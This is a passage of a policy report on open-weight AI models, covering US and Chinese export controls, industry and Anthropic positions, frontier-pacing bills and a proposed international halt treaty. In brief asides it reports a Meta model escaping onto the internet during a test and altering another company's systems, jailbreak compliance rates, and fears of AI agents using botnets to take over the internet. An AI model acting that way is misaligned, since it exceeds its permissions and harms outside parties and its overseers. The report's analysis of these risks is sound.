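The US government tightened these controls twice in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's branches abroad. Chinese companies could still rent such chips from someone else's data centre in another country. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against these rentals.

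According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. It also requires licences for exports to five more countries, with an exception for many American-owned companies. The five include Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used Nvidia's chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. The rule does not cover models that Chinese developers have already trained, and it took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to tell whether it will slow them.

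Large buyers can also influence which models their suppliers use. A supplier that wants government contracts may avoid Chinese models in all its products, because keeping two versions is expensive. PBS reports that the American company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, acknowledged basing a product on one of Moonshot's open models. If the procurement bills became law, a company like that might have to choose between a cheap model and its federal customers. Buyers could also demand safety test results, which would reward careful developers in any country.

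### The industry letter

On 24 July, while officials were weighing these options, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and others published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies on the first day and noted that Huang shared the letter in his first post on X. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft.

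The letter compares open-weight models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which companies and governments now depend on. It asks policymakers to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. The threat of a ban on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it does not mention China or K3. A company could therefore sign it to support American open models, regardless of its view of Moonshot's.

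A critique in Tech Policy Press accepts the letter's main point and calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from rules that make developers reduce foreseeable risks. The letter says little about regulating open models without banning them. It calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms", which would make sense if the developer could withdraw a model once harm appeared, but open weights cannot be recalled after release.

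### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He described two threats and said that banning American businesses from using such models would address neither.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services could use. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. Open weights may increase these risks, but banning businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals.

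Amodei made three proposals instead:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should act against large-scale distillation of American models.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests before release.

The first two mainly address the threat from authoritarian states, and the third addresses misuse and dangerous behaviour. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because they threaten it too. Without such cooperation, a testing rule would hold back American open models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

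He also rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants to settle such questions by testing each model. Testing is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but a test before release can't fully show who will use the model or how quickly defenders will respond.

### Who stood to gain

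Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were planning to sell shares to the public. A free model nearly as good as theirs threatens their prices. The New York Times reported that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. That report is compatible with Amodei's denial that Anthropic wanted a ban, since controls on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it signed the letter and has published open models.

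On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, whoever makes them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and other signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, charge customers for running open models. Many of the start-ups on the list would pay more for AI without open models. Moonshot also profits from openness, because the free weights advertise its API and business subscriptions.

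These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are false. Amodei's argument that a ban would not stop criminals is slightly more credible because he concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. The letter's signatories have an equally obvious interest in saying that open models help defenders, so that claim needs evidence from sources that don't sell chips or hosting.

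### What the government had done by December 2026

The administration backed away from a ban. The Decoder reports that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration concentrated on making American models more competitive. The letter was probably not the only reason. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then.

In early August the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

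By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put the Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models from the general market. Both procurement proposals were still awaiting a vote. In April the White House had promised to help companies detect distillation and share information about it, which Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the first major American response to the practice. But the companies did most of the work against distillation. In October Anthropic introduced defences that it said cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. Zhou notes that David Sacks suggested such defences might reduce the need for government action. The government's strongest measure, the November chip rule, applied to Chinese developers whether or not they published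 their weights.

The administration's reversal is stronger evidence for the opposition route than the veto of SB 1047. Officials were considering specific restrictions on open models, hundreds of companies objected, and the administration changed course within weeks. But most of those restrictions were barriers to Chinese products and would not have slowed frontier development. The August framework is closer to a pacing rule, since it asks developers to let the government examine their models before release. It left open models alone, but nobody has shown that the letter was the reason.

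### Safer American open models and the race

Many people on both sides of the debate would like Americans to have better open models of their own. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a leading model and will build on whatever open one is available. If the United States shut down its own open-weight development, the article argues, they would use Chinese models, and China's progress probably wouldn't slow.

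Some American companies are trying to fill the gap. Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released an open model called Beam in October. It has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as K3. Size doesn't fully determine capability, but American open models are still behind Chinese ones. In Raschka's December comparison, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the best closed models as Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

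A well-tested American model could make ordinary use safer. Its developer could filter the training data, test altered versions and give defenders early access, and a hospital could run it without worrying about hidden Chinese influence. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the most capable model with the weakest safeguards, and K3 will still be available however good the American alternative becomes.

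The policy could slow the AI race, or it could speed it up by starting a second race in open models. To win users from Moonshot, an American open model has to be about as good as Moonshot's latest, which came out only three months after K3. A company trying to match that pace will be reluctant to spend six months on safety tests. If it succeeds, Chinese developers could also study its model's weights and train on the model's outputs.

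But cheap open models may also discourage investment in frontier models, which is why Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He meant it as a criticism, and OpenAI would lose money if he were right. By the same reasoning, banning K3 would have sped up the race by protecting the income that pays for new closed models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value.

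The government could reduce the risk of a second race by attaching conditions to its help. The industry letter includes a request for the government to provide start-ups and researchers with computing power. In return, the government could require tests of altered versions and a limit on dangerous abilities that would not rise when Moonshot published a stronger model.

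## Proposals to slow frontier development and the problem of open-weight followers

Conditions on government help could make American open models safer, but they wouldn't slow the companies building the most capable closed ones. Between July and December 2026, employees of those companies, the head of Anthropic and several members of Congress proposed ways to slow that work. All the proposals face the objection that developers outside the rules would keep developing models, and that many of them publish their weights.

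### What laboratory employees and Anthropic's chief executive proposed

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors (researchers call this recursive self-improvement). It would not slow anything yet. Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause. The core request does not distinguish open from closed models, and it deals with foreign developers only by making the effort international.

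In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between pausing and pacing. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn the engine off. On that reading, a pacing rule might never require developers to go slower than they do now.

In September, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow the improvement of their models immediately, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger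 ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with each frontier company giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it. Training would continue throughout. Sufficiently capable open models would face the same safety tests as closed ones, as he had proposed in July.

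In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including three chip bills he supports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

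In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, and arguably a step backwards, because it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

### What the three bills would do

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of three federal bills. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version based developers'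 duties on their size and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

In September, Senator Adam Schiff called for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

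*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the company |
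| Main condition | evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | government approval before release | government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Limit on growth in capabilities | none | none | CAISI may set one |

Only the SAFE AI Act would directly slow development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capability or what the company puts into building them. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the MONITOR Act, a company waiting for approval to release a model could apparently keep using it internally to build the next one.

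A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to measure. For instance, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 included the scores of two OpenAI models released eight months apart. Regulators can measure inputs such as computing power more easily, but companies keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues expect that authority to apply almost at once, but they expect most of the other measures to apply only after 18 months. If open models stayed six months behind closed ones and nobody slowed down in the meantime, open models would by then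 be a year ahead of today's best closed models.

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open-weight models in any of the three bills. Requiring approval before release would arguably suit open models best, because the government can't withdraw them afterwards. But the government could not make a company in Beijing, such as Kimi K3's developer Moonshot, wait for approval. Nor could it place evaluators inside Moonshot without the company's consent. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". That could cover a Chinese model sold to American customers, but it would be much less useful against free weights on a foreign website.

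### How a slowdown could give away the lead

If Congress passed a limit on growth and American companies obeyed it, Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek could keep improving their models and might eventually catch up or pull ahead. The American companies would lose customers, and the United States would lose whatever military advantage a better model gives it. Because these followers publish their weights, criminals could also download models with the abilities that the law was meant to delay. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that open models will put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government.

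The followers may also be less careful than the companies they replace. Anthropic's essay on 2028 contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead over China with one in which China is close behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) puts that commanding lead at 12 to 24 months and reports Anthropic's warning that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards. That model dates from 2025, though, and laboratories that publish no evaluations may still run them.

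The race models support part of this objection. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its nearest rival catches up. A law could stop the leader from doing this, but it would not stop a rival the law doesn't cover from overtaking the leader.

### A worked example

How quickly frontier developers would lose their lead in a slowdown depends on how much open-weight followers rely on them. The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

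In a simple example, leaders and followers both make one month of progress per month, and the followers are six months behind. If a law halves the leaders' speed while the followers keep theirs, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes in 12 months.

Now suppose four-fifths of the followers' progress comes from copying the frontier. That part slows with the frontier, while the other fifth continues as before. The followers' speed is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, so the gap shrinks by only 0.1 months per month and takes 60 months to close.

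More generally, if the lag is L, the leaders' new speed is r and the followers' copied share is c, the time until the gap closes is

L ÷ [(1 − c) × (1 − r)].

| Share of followers' progress that is copied | Followers' speed | 4-month lag closes in | 6-month lag closes in | 7-month lag closes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Half | 0.75 | 16 months | 24 months | 28 months |
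| Four-fifths | 0.6 | 40 months | 60 months | 70 months |

The copied share affects how long the lead lasts much more than the exact lag does. Lengthening the lag from four months to seven makes the lead last 75% longer, while raising the copied share from zero to four-fifths makes it last five times as long.

The same arithmetic shows how much of their lead the leaders would lose by taking the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Each month they delay reaching a given capability shortens their lead by 1 − c months. An extra year would therefore shorten it by 12 months if followers copied none of their progress, 6 months if they copied half, and 2.4 months if they copied four-fifths. With a six-month lead, the leaders could take two extra years and stay ahead only if followers copied more than three-quarters of their progress.

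For misuse, the date on which a dangerous ability appears in an open model matters more than who is ahead. Suppose closed models would normally gain such an ability in 12 months and open models in 18. If the leaders halve their speed, closed models gain it in 24 months. Open models still gain it in 18 months if their developers copy nothing, but in 30 if they copy four-fifths of their progress from the leaders. In both cases, the slowdown doesn't make the dangerous open model arrive sooner. Without copying, though, criminals would have the ability six months before the regulated companies could offer defenders anything as good. With four-fifths copied, everyone would get another year to prepare, and defenders would keep their six-month head start.

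Followers who caught up would probably stay close behind the leaders rather than overtake them, because they would have nothing left to copy. In the four-fifths case, their own work would move them forward at a speed of only 0.2, less than half that of the slowed leaders.

The example assumes that the law cuts the leaders' speed below today's, but the limit Eth describes might not. If automated research were about to triple the leaders' speed and a rule held them at today's speed of 1, followers also moving at 1 would not catch up. However, followers might automate their own research while the rule held the leaders back. If that raised the followers' speed to 1.5 without any copying, and the leaders were at 0.5, a six-month gap would close in six months.

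### How much followers depend on the frontier

There is no reliable figure for the copied share, and the evidence points in both directions.

*America First*, a newsletter essay, attributes to the leaders of American AI companies the view that American laboratories do the research that advances the frontier, while Chinese laboratories distil the results and soon release them as open-weight models. The essay calls this view simplified. If it is right, Chinese models owe much of their capability to copying, and a slowdown at the frontier would hold back both countries. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it (Quartz, 2026). Even if true, the accusation shows how hard Alibaba tried to copy Anthropic's models, but not how much its own models improved as a result.

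Open models have stayed a few months behind even as the frontier has sped up, which also suggests that their developers copy the leaders. Copying tends to keep the gap steady, while the gap between two groups working independently with very different resources would be more likely to grow or shrink. But shared research methods, or employees who change jobs, could also keep the gap steady.

Moonshot, however, credits its own engineering for Kimi K3, which first completed UK AISI's simulated company attack about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did. Moonshot could not easily have distilled Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. But Moonshot could have learned from other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available from April.

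Followers can also copy from one another. A technique that DeepSeek publishes can help Moonshot even if the American frontier slows. Methods that American researchers have already published will also keep helping followers for some time. A slower frontier would therefore slow only part of the progress that followers make by copying.

Better evidence of how much followers' progress depends on copying may arrive soon. If the defences Anthropic introduced in October prevent most extraction of its models' reasoning, and other leading companies have similar protections, followers that depend on distillation should start to fall behind. If Chinese open models released in 2027 stay just as close to the frontier, copying probably accounts for little of their progress, and a one-sided slowdown would be riskier.

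### China's shortage of computing power

Followers who can't copy have to do more of their own research, which takes computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The main problem is chips rather than energy, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

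This comparison covers only two sites. China has other data centres, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. Still, a shortage anywhere near this size would make it hard for Chinese developers to replace copied progress with their own. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic, unlike Epoch AI, sells models and so has a commercial interest in that argument.

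Chip controls could therefore make a slowdown much safer. In the worked example, if they halved the progress that followers make on their own, the followers would move at 0.5 whatever share of their progress they copied, and the gap would stay at six months. This is why Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter controls. The controls in force until November clearly weren't that effective, because open models kept up, perhaps partly through distillation.

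Automated research would probably make chips even more important, because a company with more of them can run more AI researchers. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* cites Anthropic's finding that its models now significantly outperform humans at making AI training faster when both have the same amount of time. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill finds it far from obvious that automated research will secure America's lead permanently, as some people in the industry expect it to. An open model that was good at AI research would let every follower run many AI researchers, limited mainly by the chips it had available.

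### Models that companies keep to themselves

Other things besides a slowdown might also reduce copying. Whitfill expects developers to use their best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones, partly because rivals can train on whatever the public can use. OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning for this reason. If followers who got four-fifths of their progress from copying lost all access to the frontier, their speed would fall to 0.2, and the gap would grow even if the leaders had slowed to 0.5.

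A rule that delays only releases, like the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, could have a similar effect. The public would see open models catching up with the closed models on sale, while the gap between open models and the leading companies' unreleased models might be growing. But hospitals and software makers would also have to wait for the better models, so a larger lead would help them only if the companies shared unreleased models with defenders.

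Open-weight models may not be the main obstacle to pacing frontier development, because the most dangerous models may never be used outside a company or an army. Rules about publishing weights would not affect those models. A company could also do its most reckless work before it had anything to release. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use address this problem for American companies, but only some form of international inspection could address it for a secret Chinese model.

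### Whether the lead is worth protecting

Some critics of the race think Americans exaggerate the value of a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind and trying to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting.

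If that is China's plan, a few months of delay at the American frontier would change little, and America would do better to work on applying the models it has. A lead would matter much more if whoever first automated AI research could pull far ahead. But Amodei and the employees most want a speed limit in that case, because the leader might lose control of its own systems. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios.

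Leavy, who calls Amodei's plan a gift to China, thinks President Trump is right to see AI as a contest that someone will win. Others suspect the plan would benefit Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leader stay ahead, but it would help Anthropic less if Chinese companies ignored it. The company's commercial interest and the safety argument therefore both favour a limit that covers everyone.

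### What happens if the rules leave out open models

A law that covered only closed models would reward developers for publishing their weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example from the White House's voluntary reviews, which exclude open models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the new version from tests that the old one would face.

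The leading companies would be unlikely to give away their best models just to avoid a review, because they earn too much from them. A company in second or third place would be more tempted. If closed models had to wait six months for approval and open ones didn't, such a company could publish its weights, win users while its rivals waited, and make its money from hosting or advertising. The law would then delay closed models and speed up the release of open ones, even though a government can withdraw only the closed ones.

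Defenders of open models worry about overregulation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models worldwide, and proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers of American ones if they meet certain conditions. If Congress imposed long reviews on American open models and couldn't impose them on Chinese ones, even more developers would build on Chinese models. This is a good reason to keep the tests short and to exempt weak models, but not to exempt a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a Chinese release would not make an American one harmless.

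MacCarthy thinks the government could enforce a ban on open models that fail their tests, because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Determined criminals would still find copies, as they find other illegal goods, but ordinary businesses would stop using the model. That would hurt a follower that makes its money from American users more than one that earns its money in China or has state backing.

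He also wants to require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass the tests. He argues that by exempting open models, the government gives up something it could offer China in negotiations. The offer would be worth most to companies like Moonshot, which want foreign customers for their paid services. It would be worth much less to the Chinese government if it saw catching up as a matter of national security. Any limit on speed that applied to both countries would need that government's agreement.

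## Open weights in international agreements and export controls

The United States and China could agree to slow their developers, as long as each government could check that the other was keeping its promise. Such checks are feasible for large training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, neither government can check what people do with the copies.

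### What governments can check

Publication is easy to detect because anyone can see a new model on Hugging Face. A rival government can also download the model and run its own tests, which it can't do with a closed model unless the developer cooperates. But by then the breach can't be undone. A government that discovers a forbidden training run can demand that the other side stop it and delete the model, but if the other side's company has already published the model, the most the government can obtain is a promise not to do so again. The other side might also claim that someone leaked the weights, as someone did with the first Llama model, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

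One country's release of model weights can also undermine another's restrictions. Suppose countries A and B agree to limit training, but each sets its own rules on publishing weights. A requires its companies to withhold the weights of any model that could help someone plan a biological attack, while B lets a company publish the weights of such a model. People in A can then download it. A's companies have lost customers, its public is no safer, and its government has little reason to keep the rule.

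### What a proposed halt would mean for open models

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, propose stopping anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers can make it safe. The halt could last for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

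Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits new training according to the amount of computation:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, there are no restrictions.

The draft lets people keep using existing models, including those above the limit, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By its estimates, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. The draft would not let anyone train a successor to either model on the same scale.

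To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. No one could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At a generous 10^15 operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to break the ban.

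But 16 chips are more than enough to alter a published model. By the usual rule of thumb, the longest attempts in *Deep Ignorance* to restore filtered knowledge took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or three and a half hours on one such chip. Someone could remove an open model's safeguards with less than a hundredth of the computation that requires monitoring.

The chip limit would affect the largest open models more. Kimi K3's weights need slightly more memory than 16 standard H100s have, so many users would have to run K3 at a monitored site. This side effect would be unreliable, because 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips could easily hold K3. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has much more memory.

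The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer could match gpt-oss-120b within the 10^24 limit after about a year and a half. The coalition would therefore ban research that advances general AI. It would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

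These research limits could change open release more than the limits on training would. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, Moonshot published a technical report and key training infrastructure along with K3's weights. If the published methods are as efficient as Moonshot says, anyone who adopted them could get 2.5 times as much out of a permitted training run. The agreement would let people keep K3, but it would probably prevent Moonshot from publishing another such method.

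### Objections to the halt

The draft anticipates the objection that governments would never agree. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They think a pause by the United States alone could gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, so the coalition would need to restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out, and perhaps impose sanctions or disrupt their projects. Published weights would make it harder to hold those countries back, since they could start from K3 instead of from nothing.

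Another objection is that governments could wait for clearer signs of danger before imposing a halt. According to the draft, they have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more intrusive.

The same reply exposes a weakness in the plan, whose November 2025 draft assumes that people can safely keep using existing models. A year later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI found comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If governments decided that such a model was too dangerous to leave in use, they would have to monitor everyone with enough hardware to run it. Each more capable open release makes it harder to rely only on limiting training.

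Some critics worry about how much power the draft would give governments. It would let them track chips and watch researchers, and would initially put an executive council of the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer is reasonable if someone is likely to build one soon, but it will not satisfy people who support open weights because they distrust any small group controlling AI, including a council of two governments.

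Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will get ahead is another objection to a halt. The MIRI draft tries to address that fear through verification, but it acknowledges that giving up America's lead would be a drawback of its proposal.

### What China's draft export controls cover

A government can also restrict open models without a treaty by limiting what its companies export. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are in AI and concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before exporting a listed technology.

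China's export controls would make some AI exports illegal. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that these include core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data, core technologies of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, and technology for generating malicious code with AI.

Other technologies would need a licence. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists three tests for a large model, any one of which is enough: using at least 10^26 training operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence whatever their size.

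What a licence involves depends on how the company supplies the model. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | not a technology export |
| On its own cloud servers abroad | automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on a foreign customer's systems | licence needed, except for lightweight versions |
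| By publishing the weights | automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | outside the controls |

An automatic licence usually lets a company export as soon as it reports the export. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. 荣 expects the controls to have no real effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten despite having only 1.6 trillion parameters, is also exempt because its weights are public.

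The draft therefore gives Chinese companies an incentive to publish their models' weights. If Baidu wanted to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign bank's servers, it would probably need a full licence, but if it published the weights, the bank could install the model itself. The incentive is weak because most customers can use an API, which the controls don't cover.

The top-ten test covers capable models that use too little computation to reach a compute threshold, a gap in the Californian and European rules. But it would be a poor test of danger, because a model that falls from tenth place to eleventh is no less capable. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting an industrial advantage, but an old model that can write malicious code remains a threat to any hospital that hasn't fixed its software.

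### Whether China is moving towards restriction

The Chinese government has reasons to favor open release. Xinhua presents open models as a way to give poorer countries advanced, affordable AI, and contrasts them with a Western "closed" approach that benefits a few companies and nations. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year. Free weights spread Chinese technology in countries where Chinese companies can't easily sell subscriptions. Foreign users can also run the models on their own chips, which helps Chinese developers who are short of chips.

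The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and says it wants to help developing countries build their own AI. Restricting open weights would undermine this diplomacy.

Even so, officials have considered stricter rules. Gradient Flow's July blog post *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says they had been discussing limits on foreign access since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI and covered unreleased models. In July, Trivium China, a research firm, described Chinese open models as under pressure from both Beijing and Washington. The October draft is much closer to light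 registration than to a ban.

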